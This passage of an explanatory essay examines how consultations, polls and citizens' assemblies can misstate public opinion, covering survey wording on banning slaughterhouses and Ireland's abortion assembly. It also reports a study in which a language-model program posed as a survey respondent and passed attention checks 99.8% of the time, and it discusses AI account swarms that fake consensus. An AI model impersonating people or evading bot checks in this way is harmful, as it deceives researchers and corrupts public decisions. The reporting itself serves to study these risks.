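A similar dispute is under way in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people named on comments against air-quality rules told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not sent them. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that Chevron funded a group that campaigned against the region's heat pump rule. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes.

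### Real people sending supplied text

Many mass submissions come from real people who agreed to take part but did not write the text. When Britain consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came through campaigns. Davey (2023) reported in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that 26% of individual responses to an Australian consultation on vaping contained template text supplied by a tobacco and vaping industry campaign.

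Someone who sends a template response may believe every word of it but lack the time, confidence or English to write their own. Busy people sign petitions for the same reason. The Critic defended this kind of participation after allegations that tobacco lobbyists were behind the responses to a European Union consultation on vape taxes. It argued that people respond when a policy affects their daily lives, and that 18,480 responses were not many for a tax on tens of millions of people. In 2018, 4.6 million people answered an EU consultation on changing the clocks. A large response from the people who would pay a tax is not in itself a sign of fraud.

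An official can respect these people by counting senders and arguments separately. If 1,000 people send the same letter, up to 1,000 people hold the opinion, but they supplied only one argument, and their judgments are not independent. The count also depends on the size of the campaign's mailing list, so it shows how many supporters the organisers could reach rather than what share of the public agrees with them.

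AI tools make shared text harder to recognise because they can word each letter differently. The tobacco company Philip Morris offered such a tool to people responding to a European consultation. Users chose from eleven "important aspects" of the issue, and the tool wrote a response. According to *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, by the anti-smoking group Génération Sans Tabac, only one of the eleven favoured stricter regulation. Researchers also found at least 50 cases in which the tool had added arguments against regulation that the user had not selected. In DutchNews.nl's *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, Philip Morris called the campaign "a legitimate contribution" to democracy and denied steering the responses.

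If the researchers are right, those 50 submissions came from real people who probably do oppose the rules, but some of the reasons they give are the company's. A department that reads submissions to learn why people object would mistake the company's concerns for theirs. AI can also submit one person's real opinion many times. Planning Magazine describes a British service that automatically sends one citizen's objection to housing to every project under review.

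### AI systems that answer surveys

Online opinion polls can also attract fake responses, even though researchers choose whom to ask instead of waiting for people to respond. Many of these polls draw on panels of volunteers who earn a small payment for each survey, which gives people a reason to automate their answers even if they don't care about the result.

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested existing safeguards against fake respondents. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), he built a program that used a language model to answer surveys as an assigned person. It kept track of its earlier answers and matched its writing to that person's level of education. In 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents, it passed 99.8% of the time. It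 could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it. That would corrupt an experiment even if nobody intended it, since the program might produce those answers simply because they were plausible.

Westwood then calculated that 10 to 52 false responses, depending on the poll, would have changed the apparent leader in seven national polls taken before the 2024 US presidential election. The numbers are small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a candidate with a one-point lead is ahead by 15 respondents, so 16 false ones can reverse the order. Reversing a poll in which 80% agree would take hundreds. Polls on moral questions are therefore easiest to reverse when a country is evenly divided, which is also when a majority attracts the most attention.

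Westwood measured what one program could do in tests and calculated, rather than observed, the effect on election polls. Neither result measures how many respondents in today's surveys are AI systems. Polls that recruit by post from a list of addresses are less exposed than open panels, because one person cannot easily join many times.

### Simulated majorities and real opinions

Removing false responses corrects a tally only if they haven't changed anyone's mind. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Science, 2026), Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues argue that fake majorities can produce real ones. They describe how one operator can direct a swarm of AI-controlled accounts, each with a lasting identity and a memory, towards a shared goal. The accounts join online communities, talk to the members and adjust to their reactions. Members get the impression that many separate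 people have reached the same view, and Schroeder and colleagues call this impression "synthetic consensus".

The argument next relies on social proof, the tendency to treat what other people think or do as evidence of what is right. This is often sensible when those people are independent, but a swarm makes one source look like a hundred. Some real people adopt the view, and others who disagree fall silent because they believe they are alone. Both changes make the apparent majority larger. A later poll could find sincere agreement among real people, and checking respondents' identities would not reveal where that agreement came from.

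Experimental evidence supports part of this chain. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some new comments on a news website one false upvote or downvote. A false upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by an average of 25%. False downvotes had no lasting effect on ratings because other readers corrected them. So one fake endorsement can attract real ones, but people do not follow every signal.

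People can rate a stranger's comment in a moment and give up nothing by doing so, whereas reasons, friends and habits hold their moral views in place. Schroeder and colleagues' account is a forecast based on separate findings about AI systems, online networks and social influence, not on an experiment in which a swarm changed what a population believed. Each step in the forecast is plausible, but the size of the combined effect is unknown.

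### What identity checks cost

The obvious remedy is to make respondents prove who they are, which Ireland's health department did not do when it consulted on vaping between November 2023 and January 2024. It received 15,821 responses. The department wanted the views of Irish residents only, but a lobbying group in the United States had publicised the consultation. According to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024), the department had collected no identifying information, so it could not identify any response as fraudulent and accepted everyone who ticked a box saying they lived in Ireland.

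Identity checks would have dealt with foreign and invented respondents, but they would not have stopped a company from paying real residents to respond, which is what the headline alleges. They also put off genuine respondents. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told The Guardian, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, that every barrier against bots "also makes it harder for real people to take part". A 15-year-old who vapes or a shop worker whose employer sells vapes to children may not want to give the government a name. Others have no suitable documents or give up when the form becomes too long.

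These losses can skew the result as well as reduce the number of responses. Suppose 600 supporters and 400 opponents of a measure want to respond, and an identity check deters 10% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents. The count would then be 540 to 240, and measured support would rise from 60% to 69% even though nobody had changed their mind or sent a fake response. An agency could estimate this effect by inviting a random sample of people to respond, asking only half of them for proof of identity, and comparing the two groups.

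Checking afterwards has a drawback too, because it can discard genuine comments. The Southern California agency has considered a secure portal for future comments, but for the 2025 batch it could only email people and ask. Of the 172 comments it checked, people confirmed two, disowned three and never replied about the other 167. Counting only confirmed comments would have discarded those 167 along with the three, even though the people who never replied may have meant what they wrote.

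## How question wording moved support for banning slaughterhouses

Agreement can mislead even when every respondent is real and sincere, because a small change to the question can change the result. In October 2017 the Sentience Institute, an American think tank that looks for ways to help farmed animals, asked 1,094 adults whether they agreed with the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". Of those with an opinion, 47.4% agreed (Anthis, 2017, *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*). Including "no opinion" answers lowers the figure to about 42%, which is still several times the share of Americans who are vegetarian.

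The result surprised its author, who had registered a prediction of between 15% and 42%. It also seemed to conflict with another answer. Of the respondents with an opinion, 97.5% agreed that eating animals or being vegetarian is a personal choice and that nobody had the right to tell them which to do, so nearly everyone who supported the ban must have agreed with that too.

Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray of Oklahoma State University thought the figure "seemed outrageous" and suspected that many people did not know what a slaughterhouse was. They put almost the same questions into their monthly survey of at least 1,000 people, and 47% agreed with the ban (Norwood and Murray, 2018, *Food Demand Survey*). They then asked those who agreed whether they had known that slaughterhouses turn livestock into meat, and that they could not eat meat without slaughterhouses. About 27% of this group said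 no. Counting all of them as opponents reduces support to 34%.

That correction could be wrong in either direction. Some people who learned what a slaughterhouse was may still have wanted to ban it, while others may have claimed to know because admitting ignorance is embarrassing. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found 49.1% support in 2021 among those with an opinion. Almost half of Americans reliably agree with the statement, but the repeat surveys used the same wording and would reproduce any misunderstanding it caused.

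### The same ban with arguments attached

A different question produced a very different result in two surveys that the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran in 2022 and described in *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. Respondents read that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal, and a note described these as places "where farmed animals are killed to then be sold as meat". They also read an argument from each side. Supporters of the ban said that killing animals is wrong and that no way of killing them for meat is humane. Opponents said that people have a right to eat meat, that current practices are humane and keep meat affordable, and that the law could prevent cruel killing without a ban.

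In the July survey, half of the 700 respondents had to explain their answer. A larger survey in August and September asked everyone to explain theirs. The table gives the Rethink Priorities results, weighted to match the US population.

| Survey | What respondents saw | Sample | Support for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthis, 2017 | One-sentence statement | 1,094 | 47% of those with an opinion |
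| Norwood and Murray, 2018 | The same statement | At least 1,000 | 47% |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Definition and arguments | 350 | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Definition, arguments and a request for reasons | 350 | 8% |
| Rethink Priorities, August–September 2022 | Definition, arguments and a request for reasons | 2,698 | 16% |

Part of the gap comes from whether "don't know" answers are counted. Excluding them from the largest survey would raise support from 16% to 19%, still far below 47%.

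The evidence that asking for reasons reduced support is weaker. The 95% confidence intervals for the two July groups overlap, at 11% to 35% without the request and 4% to 14% with it. Before weighting, support was 16.5% and 11.5%. With groups of this size, the confidence interval for that five-point gap runs from about zero to ten points. Most of the fall from 47% came with the new question, but Rethink Priorities had also changed the source of its sample and the answer options, so the surveys don't show how much each change contributed.

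The Sentience Institute survey's author replied that no wording is objectively correct, and that a simple statement comes closest to what readers imagine when they see a headline figure. He also pointed to a 2021 question that gave both sides. It asked people to place themselves on a scale from 1 to 6, between continuing to use animals for the meat people are used to and banning all animal farming to reduce harm to humans and animals. The average answer was 4.12, which leans towards the ban.

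This objection is fair, because the Rethink Priorities question gave supporters of a ban the absolute claim that killing animals is wrong, while it gave opponents the reassurance that current practices are humane. Anyone who believed the reassurance had little reason to want a ban. But the 2021 question leaned the other way. It described a move to plant-based foods and cultured foods grown from animal cells, which made a ban sound like less of a sacrifice.

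### Shopping and voting

Americans can eat a lot of meat and still sincerely want to ban its production, so their eating habits don't by themselves disprove the higher figure. USDA's *Animal protein continues to be plentiful for U.S. consumers* estimates 228.8 pounds of meat per consumer in 2026. Sentience Institute's *New poll shows majority uncomfortable with animal farming* (2017) quotes Anthis arguing that people can eat turkey at Thanksgiving and still want society as a whole to move away from animal farming. Someone might support a ban without giving up meat because a ban would apply to everyone, while one person giving up meat changes very little.

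There is good evidence that people vote differently from how they shop. Norwood (2012), in *The private provision of animal‐friendly eggs and pork*, describes strong support for animal-friendly food in the voting booth but not in the grocery store, and suggests that voters and shoppers may partly be different people. In 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which set minimum space requirements for hens, pigs and calves. Votes are therefore a better check on the surveys than meat sales are.

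Denver voted in November 2024 on closing its only slaughterhouse and forbidding new ones. Denver7's *Denver's only slaughterhouse survives as voters reject Initiated Ordinance 309* gives an unofficial count of 35.74% for the ban and 64.26% against. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), the ban would have eliminated 160 jobs at a plant that processes about 1,500 lambs a day. In Sioux Falls, South Dakota, 48% of voters supported a ban on new slaughterhouses in 2022. That share is close to the Sentience Institute's figure but may not reflect opposition to slaughterhouses in general. Rethink Priorities quotes a comment saying that the campaign's organisers had no objection to slaughterhouses outside the city. Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming, also in 2022, with 37% in favour.

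All of these proposals were milder than a national ban on slaughterhouses. Denver's residents could have kept buying meat from elsewhere, and most still voted no. The 36% who voted yes are more than double the share who supported a ban in Rethink Priorities' larger survey. But they were choosing whether to close one lamb plant in a liberal city, so neither figure can be used to predict the other.

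### Why wording changes answers

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some Americans whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked others whether they agreed with the reverse. About 60% agreed with the first statement and 57% with the second. If everyone had answered consistently, the two figures would have added up to 100%. The extra 17 points suggest that about 17% of people would have agreed with either statement.

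If the same rate of acquiescence held in the slaughterhouse survey, 17% of those with an opinion would have agreed with any statement, and support for the ban among the others would be (47.4 − 17)/(100 − 17), or about 37%. So acquiescence could explain some of the gap between the surveys, but probably not most of it. It may explain even less, since *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?* (Britton and Norwood, 2022) found no significant acquiescence when some statements on topics such as voting were reversed.

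People also make up answers on the spot, as some did when asked about invented issues. Someone who has never thought about a subject may react to the tone of the question. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 54% of Americans with an opinion thought the country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, but 75% thought it should not "allow" them. Schuman and Presser found a large gap again in the 1970s. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz later traced it to indifferent people, who said no to both forbidding and allowing the speeches. "Ban" is a harsh word like "forbid", so asking whether the law should allow slaughterhouses might have produced more opposition.

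Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a person look good. Stanley Presser and Linda Stinson found in 1998 that Americans' claims of weekly religious attendance fell by about a third when people filled in a form themselves or listed the day's activities, instead of answering an interviewer's direct question. The Sentience Institute's respondents answered online, and the survey did not name the organisation behind it. Both should have reduced this bias, though respondents may still have wanted to see themselves as kind to animals.

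A short statement can also leave out what people would have to give up. Britton and Norwood tested this in 2019 by giving about half the respondents the original statement and the rest a longer one that read "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat". Lengthening this statement and two similar ones reduced agreement. In a quick tally of 1,528 responses, which Norwood did not confirm, 26% agreed with the short version and 18% with the long one.

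These respondents could choose a neutral midpoint, and 37% did, which makes the drop in support from 47% to 26% look larger than it was. Among those who took a side, support was 42% for the short statement and 24% for the long one. The long statement also measured something slightly different, because agreeing with it meant making a promise. A person might support a national ban without being willing to give up meat before it took effect.

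Earlier questions can affect later answers too. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether communist reporters from abroad should be allowed to work in the United States. About 37% said yes when this question came first. When it followed a question about letting American reporters work in the Soviet Union, 73% said yes, presumably because refusing would then have seemed unfair.

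Respondents to the 2017 slaughterhouse survey saw seven other statements before the one about banning slaughterhouses, including one about discomfort with the food industry's use of animals and another about animals' ability to feel pain. Anthis kept the order fixed to make the survey easier to follow, and acknowledged that this might have been a mistake. Britton and Norwood later varied the order of similar statements among 2,354 people. They found that earlier answers influenced later ones only slightly, so order is unlikely to account for much of the 47%.

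### When the facts stay the same

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording, order or presentation, but not in substance. Adding "and will stop eating meat" is not a clear case, because it gives some people new information and asks for a commitment. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tried to isolate the effect in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) by asking people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600.

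One group of 152 people was asked to choose between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 was asked to choose between 400 deaths for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to people's tendency to avoid risk when they think about gains and to accept it when they think about losses.

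In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel questioned whether the two descriptions were equivalent. He showed that many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option sound better than saving exactly 200. When he made clear that the numbers were exact, the effect disappeared. The reversal may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of ambiguous words, but it is still a problem for anyone citing the 72% as moral support for a policy.

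Training in moral reasoning does not seem to protect people from framing effects. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem, along with dilemmas about a runaway trolley in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. The philosophers' answers changed with framing and order at least as much as those of other academics. Making them pause to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, so a person's report of having a settled view is weak evidence that they have one.

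### Whether there was an opinion to measure

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on the issues that pollsters ask about. When the same Americans answered the same questions at two-year intervals, many changed sides without any clear pattern. On this account, asking people about slaughterhouses partly creates the opinions that a survey records.

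John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a different explanation in 1992. They argued that most people hold several considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones, and answer from whichever come to mind. This fits a well-known result from the General Social Survey, a long-running US study. In the mid-1980s, no more than about a quarter of respondents said the country spent too little on "welfare", while nearly two-thirds said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". "Welfare" may make people think of waste and dependence, and "assistance to the poor" may make them think of people in need, but the same person can care about both.

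Attitudes to meat fit Zaller and Feldman's account fairly well. In the 2017 survey, about 70% of those with an opinion felt some discomfort with how the food industry uses animals. When the animal advocacy group Faunalytics asked 1,049 Americans about standard farming practices, between 71% and 85% disapproved, according to Sentient Media's *More Than 71% of Americans Oppose Common Factory Farming Practices*. Concern about cruelty therefore appears under several question wordings, as does the belief that eating meat is a personal choice. The word "slaughterhouse" probably makes people think of cruelty, while a reminder of the right to eat meat makes them think of personal choice.

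However, people can have considerations on both sides without having weighed them. In 2017, 47.4% of those with an opinion supported a ban on slaughterhouses but only 32.5% supported a ban on animal farming, even though farming animals for meat depends on slaughter. Some respondents may have wanted to keep dairy and egg farms, but others had probably not connected the two proposals. Many people seem to have had genuine concerns about animals but no settled view on banning slaughterhouses.

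The 47% is therefore poor evidence that Americans have converged on abolishing slaughterhouses, and the 16% is poor evidence that they do not care about animals. When a question brings only one consideration to mind, people can agree whether or not that consideration outweighs the others. The likelihood ratio of such an answer is close to 1, so it adds little support to the view.

### What better questions can fix

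Pollsters can give random halves of a sample different wordings and publish both results. This shows how much the answer depends on the wording, but not which result to believe. Averaging the 47% and the 16% would give about 32%, which would not measure support for either proposal as respondents saw it. Randomising the order of questions doesn't remove bias either. Britton and Norwood cite the psychologist Fritz Strack's point that the questions influence people, so shuffling them only spreads the bias around.

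Balanced items pair a statement with its opposite, so that the answers of people who agree with everything cancel out. Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026) records that the Sentience Institute's later questions include "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses". The institute has also published its data for other researchers to check, and *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) covers 7,165 people across six rounds. But balancing does not correct for misunderstanding. Someone who thinks a slaughterhouse is an unusually cruel kind of farm can support the ban in one item and reject the opposite statement in the other, so their answers look consistent.

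Listing a ban's drawbacks in the question shows respondents the trade-offs, but researchers have to decide which drawbacks to list. A question that mentions higher prices and lost jobs but not animal suffering is as one-sided as a question that mentions only animal suffering, and nobody knows what meat substitutes would cost after a national ban. Researchers can instead ask people to choose between options that each combine several features. *How U.S. Voters Respond To Candidates Making Farmed Animal Policy Proposals* (JLRiedi, 2025) describes a Faunalytics experiment of this kind, which measured how farmed-animal policies affected voters' choices while accounting for candidates' other characteristics. Respondents have to weigh the policy against other things they care about, but they still lose nothing by choosing an imaginary candidate they would reject in a real election.

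Interviewing the same people again can show whether individuals keep their views, which repeated surveys of new people cannot. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, each survey would report about 50% support, yet about half of the people would change sides between interviews. Stability is still a limited measure of quality, because a person who misunderstands "slaughterhouse" in January may give the same answer in June for the same reason.

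## Who takes part and who leaves: Ireland's assembly on abortion

Even a fair question can give a misleading result if the people who answer it differ from those who don't. Citizens' assemblies try to avoid this by recruiting ordinary people at random. Members hear evidence, have time to discuss it, and then vote. Ireland's assembly on abortion is probably the best-known example, because voters later reached the same conclusion in a national referendum.

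Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution in 1983. It acknowledged the right to life of "the unborn" and the equal right to life of the mother (referendum.ie, *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*, 2018), which ruled out abortion in almost all circumstances. In 2015, 26 Irish women had legal abortions in Ireland and 3,451 had them in the UK, according to newDemocracy's *Citizens' Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017).

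Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, set up the assembly in 2016, with 99 members and a judge, Mary Laffoy, as chair. The polling firm RED C recruited the members door to door, using quotas for age, gender, social class and region. It turned away anyone who had campaigned on the assembly's topics. Members spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. They heard from 25 experts, 17 advocacy and other groups, and six women whom the amendment had affected, according to Laffoy's statement to a parliamentary committee (Oireachtas, 2017). They then voted in a series of ballots.

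| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep the constitutional provision in full | 87% against |
| Replace or amend it instead of deleting it | 56% in favour |
| Replace it with a clause letting parliament legislate on abortion | 57% in favour |
| Allow abortion after rape | 89% in favour |
| Allow abortion for socio-economic reasons | 72% in favour |
| Allow abortion without restriction as to reasons | 64% in favour |

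The last figure attracted the most attention. Her.ie reported the count as 52 to 29, with six people preferring not to give an opinion. Including those six in the total lowers support to 60%. The 52 also disagreed about time limits. Twenty-five would allow abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks, 23 up to 22 weeks and four with no limit. But members had a good deal of control over what they voted on. During the final weekend, they expanded the list of possible grounds for abortion from eight to 13.

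### Leavers, replacements and seven improper recruits

When participants drop out before the final count (attrition), their absence can create or enlarge a majority, just as an identity check can if it deters more opponents than supporters. If a room of 60 supporters and 40 opponents loses 5% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents, support rises from 60% to about 70%.

The Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* records 24 replacement members before the February 2017 meeting, 13 of whom joined after the first weekend on abortion. Four more people then withdrew, and Laffoy left their seats empty because newcomers would have missed too much. That left 95 members, of whom 92 attended the final weekend. Most of those who left gave personal reasons such as illness or a new job, but no published record shows what they thought about abortion.

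The vote counts limit how much this could have mattered. The 52 people who voted for unrestricted access would have been a majority even if all 99 seats had been full and everyone else had voted no. Even if all 13 late arrivals voted yes, leaving them out would still give a majority of 39 to 29. Replacements could have distorted the result more if their views differed from those of the people they replaced, since RED C matched them on demographics and not on opinions. To reverse the majority, at least 12 of the 24 replacements who voted yes would have had to take the place of people who would have voted no. That seems unlikely, especially since 20 of the 53 people replaced over the assembly's whole life never attended a meeting, and so had not sat through a discussion they might have disliked.

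A more embarrassing problem emerged in early 2018, when the assembly had moved on to how Ireland runs referendums. After a random check, its staff discovered that one RED C recruiter had recruited seven new members by phone through friends and family. According to a statement by the Citizens' Assembly (2018), the seven attended only the January 2018 meeting, nine months after the abortion vote. Laffoy concluded that their participation made the majority view impossible to determine on four questions: holding several referendums at once, counting votes with more than two options, early voting, and voting over several days.

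None of the seven improper recruits voted on abortion. The Pro Life Campaign still argued, in the Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report* (2018), that the discovery put a "question mark" over whether to hold the abortion referendum. RTÉ reported that RED C apologised and suspended the recruiter. The firm's audit found no earlier breaches, though RED C was checking its own work. Even if seven of the yes votes on unrestricted abortion had come from improper recruits, removing them would have left 45 votes to 29 in favour.

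### Complaints about members and speakers

Opponents of abortion had objected to the membership from the start. The Pro Life Campaign said in The Irish Catholic's *Inclusion of abortion campaigner on Citizens' Assembly criticised* that a prominent pro-choice campaigner was tweeting about having been chosen. If so, the screening had failed at least once, since the rules excluded campaigners, though not people who just held strong opinions. Politicians and members of the public also complained that some counties had no members. This objection is weaker because RED C had drawn its areas to match the distribution of the population, and reserving a seat for every county could have made the sample less representative.

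The choice of speakers caused a longer argument. One expert, Patricia Lohr, was medical director of the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, which provided abortions to Irish women. Another, Gilda Sedgh, came from the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation in New York. A speaker from the anti-abortion group Family & Life told members that the presence of these two showed someone was guiding them "towards a predetermined outcome". The Pro Life Campaign wanted a full weekend for people who believed the amendment had done good, including parents of children with Down syndrome, according to The Irish Times' *Pro Life Campaign says choice of speakers at Citizens' Assembly not balanced*.

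Laffoy replied that members had asked how British doctors carry out abortions and how Irish law compared with other countries' laws. In The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly chair defends presence of abortion advocates*, she added that the ethics sessions had always included both sides. Members' requests explain the choice of topics better than the choice of speakers, since someone whose employer did not provide abortions could have described British practice. But the assembly also gave anti-abortion groups time to make their case, and members questioned speakers from both sides, which made the process very different from the film in the caged-hens example. The ballots cannot show how much any speaker changed members' opinions, because they record only final positions.

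### The referendum as an outside check

On 25 May 2018, voters decided whether to delete the amendment and let parliament regulate abortion. Ipsos MRBI (2018) gives the official result as 66.4% in favour on a 64% turnout. Those who voted in favour made up 42% of the whole electorate, according to politicalreform.ie's *Analysis of the abortion (8th amendment) referendum, May 2018* (2018).

The Journal wrote that the public had agreed with the assembly "almost to the number", comparing the 66% who voted to remove the amendment with the assembly's 64%. But the two votes were on different questions. The 64% supported abortion without restriction as to reasons, whereas a person could vote to remove the amendment because they wanted to allow abortion only after rape. In the assembly, 87% voted against keeping the amendment unchanged, about 20 points more than the referendum majority. Before the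 referendum, though, the government had published plans to allow abortion on request up to 12 weeks, and many voters therefore knew what was likely to follow. Even so, the close match is partly luck, because even a perfectly random sample of 81 people has a margin of error of about ten points.

A poll taken soon after the assembly's vote shows how far its members' views were from the public's. In The Journal's *New poll says Irish public want abortion laws to change*, 23% of the public supported abortion on request, compared with 64% of the assembly. Support for abortion for socio-economic reasons was 21% among the public and 72% in the assembly. The two groups were much closer on abortion after rape, at 76% and 89%. The ballots don't show whether the evidence and discussion changed members' minds or whether the people willing to give up five weekends were more liberal to begin with.

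The referendum shows that the assembly anticipated the public's willingness to remove the amendment. But it is not an independent test, because the assembly helped bring it about. Broadcasters carried many of the assembly's sessions live, and a parliamentary committee worked from its report. A referendum also cannot show that the public was right, since majorities of about two-thirds both approved the amendment in 1983 (about 67%) and removed it in 2018 (66.4%).

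### Why a bigger sample can be worse

Before its meetings the assembly invited anyone to send in their views and received about 13,075 submissions, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Submissions on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution*. Staff drew a random sample of 300 for members to read. Family & Life counted about 70% of that sample in favour of keeping the amendment unchanged, but in the referendum seventeen months later 33.6% of voters chose to keep it.

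Self-selection, people deciding for themselves whether to take part, can easily produce a gap like this. Suppose the public is split 50–50, and supporters of a proposal reply to an invitation at a rate of 6% while opponents reply at 3%. Out of 10,000 people invited, 300 supporters and 150 opponents reply, so the sample shows 67% support. Sending more invitations makes matters worse:

| People invited | Replies | Measured support | 95% interval a pollster would report |
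|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 67% | 53% to 80% |
| 10,000 | 450 | 67% | 62% to 71% |
| 100,000 | 4,500 | 67% | 65% to 68% |

The true figure is 50% in every row. The usual margin of error measures only chance variation in the sample, which shrinks as more people reply. The bias stays the same, so more replies make the pollster more confident in a wrong answer.

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error of any sample's average, whether or not the sample is random:

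error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. For a yes-or-no question, σ is 0.5 when people are evenly split and less otherwise. The correlation between being in the sample and holding the opinion is ρ. It is different from r, the correlation between people's errors that limits the effective number of voices. Random sampling keeps ρ near zero. In the example, f is 0.045, σ is 0.5 and ρ is about 0.072, which gives an error of 0.072 × 4.6 × 0.5, or 17 points.

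Rearranging the formula gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

effective sample size = f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Meng applied this to polls before the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, meaning that his supporters were very slightly less likely to be counted. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) would be about as informative as 400 answers from a random sample. In 2021, Valerie Bradley and colleagues, including Meng, found that a survey of American Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week had overestimated first-dose Covid vaccination by 17 points, while a survey of about 1,000 people came much closer.

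The same formula applies to the Irish submissions. If the 70% count is right and opinion among the 3.4 million registered voters matched the referendum, ρ was about 0.05, and opponents of repeal were more than four times as likely to write in as supporters. On those assumptions, the 13,075 submissions were about as accurate a guide to public opinion as asking two voters at random. The comparison is rough, because opinion may have shifted before the referendum and people living abroad could also write in. Drawing 300 submissions at random didn't help, because the people who wrote them had still selected themselves. By contrast, the Ipsos MRBI exit poll interviewed 4,501 randomly chosen voters as they left polling stations and came within 1.3 points of the result.

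The submissions can't be used as a count of public opinion, but they supplied arguments and personal stories that members might not have heard otherwise.

### What a lottery can balance

Assemblies begin with random invitations, but accepting one is voluntary. Bailey Flanigan and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that typically 2% to 5% of the people contacted are willing to take part. Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 letters in 2019 and received roughly 1,700 volunteers for 110 places. Nobody knows the equivalent rate for Ireland. Laffoy writes in the Citizens' Assembly's *The Manner in Which Referenda Are Held & Fixed Term Parliaments* (2018) that how many people turned down a place because of the commitment is unknown.

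People's reasons for refusing an invitation to an assembly may be related to their views. The political scientist Vincent Jacquet interviewed Belgians who had declined such invitations. Some had no time or disliked public meetings, some didn't feel competent to take part, and others expected politicians to ignore the outcome. An assembly without the last group will probably contain too many people who trust institutions.

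Organisers correct for some of this by choosing members from the pool of volunteers to meet quotas. Usually many different panels would meet them. Flanigan and colleagues showed that a widely used selection method gave some volunteers almost no chance of a place. Their own algorithm chooses among the valid panels by a lottery designed to make the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. The lottery is fairer to the volunteers and makes it harder for an organiser to favour anyone.

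But an algorithm can balance only the characteristics that organisers record, and only among people who volunteered. Suppose young and old people are both split 50–50 on an issue, and in each age group 6% of supporters and 3% of opponents volunteer. Even if the algorithm selects exactly the right number of young and old members, on average 67% of them will be supporters.

One remedy is to ask volunteers for their opinion and set a quota for that too. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which commissioned a citizens' jury on assisted dying in England in 2024, said the jurors matched the public in attitudes as well as demographics, according to AOL's *Citizens' jury in England backs assisted dying for terminally ill*. The jury backed a change in the law, but critics quoted in FATE's *Assisted dying law change backed by 'citizens' jury'* objected that most jurors had favoured one from the start.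 A representative jury should start with such a majority, given that Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2026) reports 68% and 70% support in two surveys of the public. But the critics have a point about what the verdict can show, because a majority that already existed is not evidence that the discussion persuaded anyone.

Paying people may also widen the pool. The Irish assembly covered travel and childcare but paid no fee, and Laffoy thought it common sense that self-selection had played some part. A British assembly on Brexit paid its members £200 a weekend. Its organisers and others told Laffoy's staff that payment helps carers and people on low incomes, and attracts people not motivated by civic enthusiasm. Laffoy also saw a risk that some would come only for the money. Shorter service might help too, since only 61 of the 152 people who served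 on the Irish assembly stayed for all 18 months.

### What discussion does to opinions

To find out whether discussion changes minds, researchers need to know what members thought beforehand and how their views would have changed without it. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample, bring its members together to discuss balanced briefing materials and question experts, and then survey them again. The better studies also survey a control group that doesn't attend. If support rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group, the discussion accounts for about eight points and outside events for the other four.

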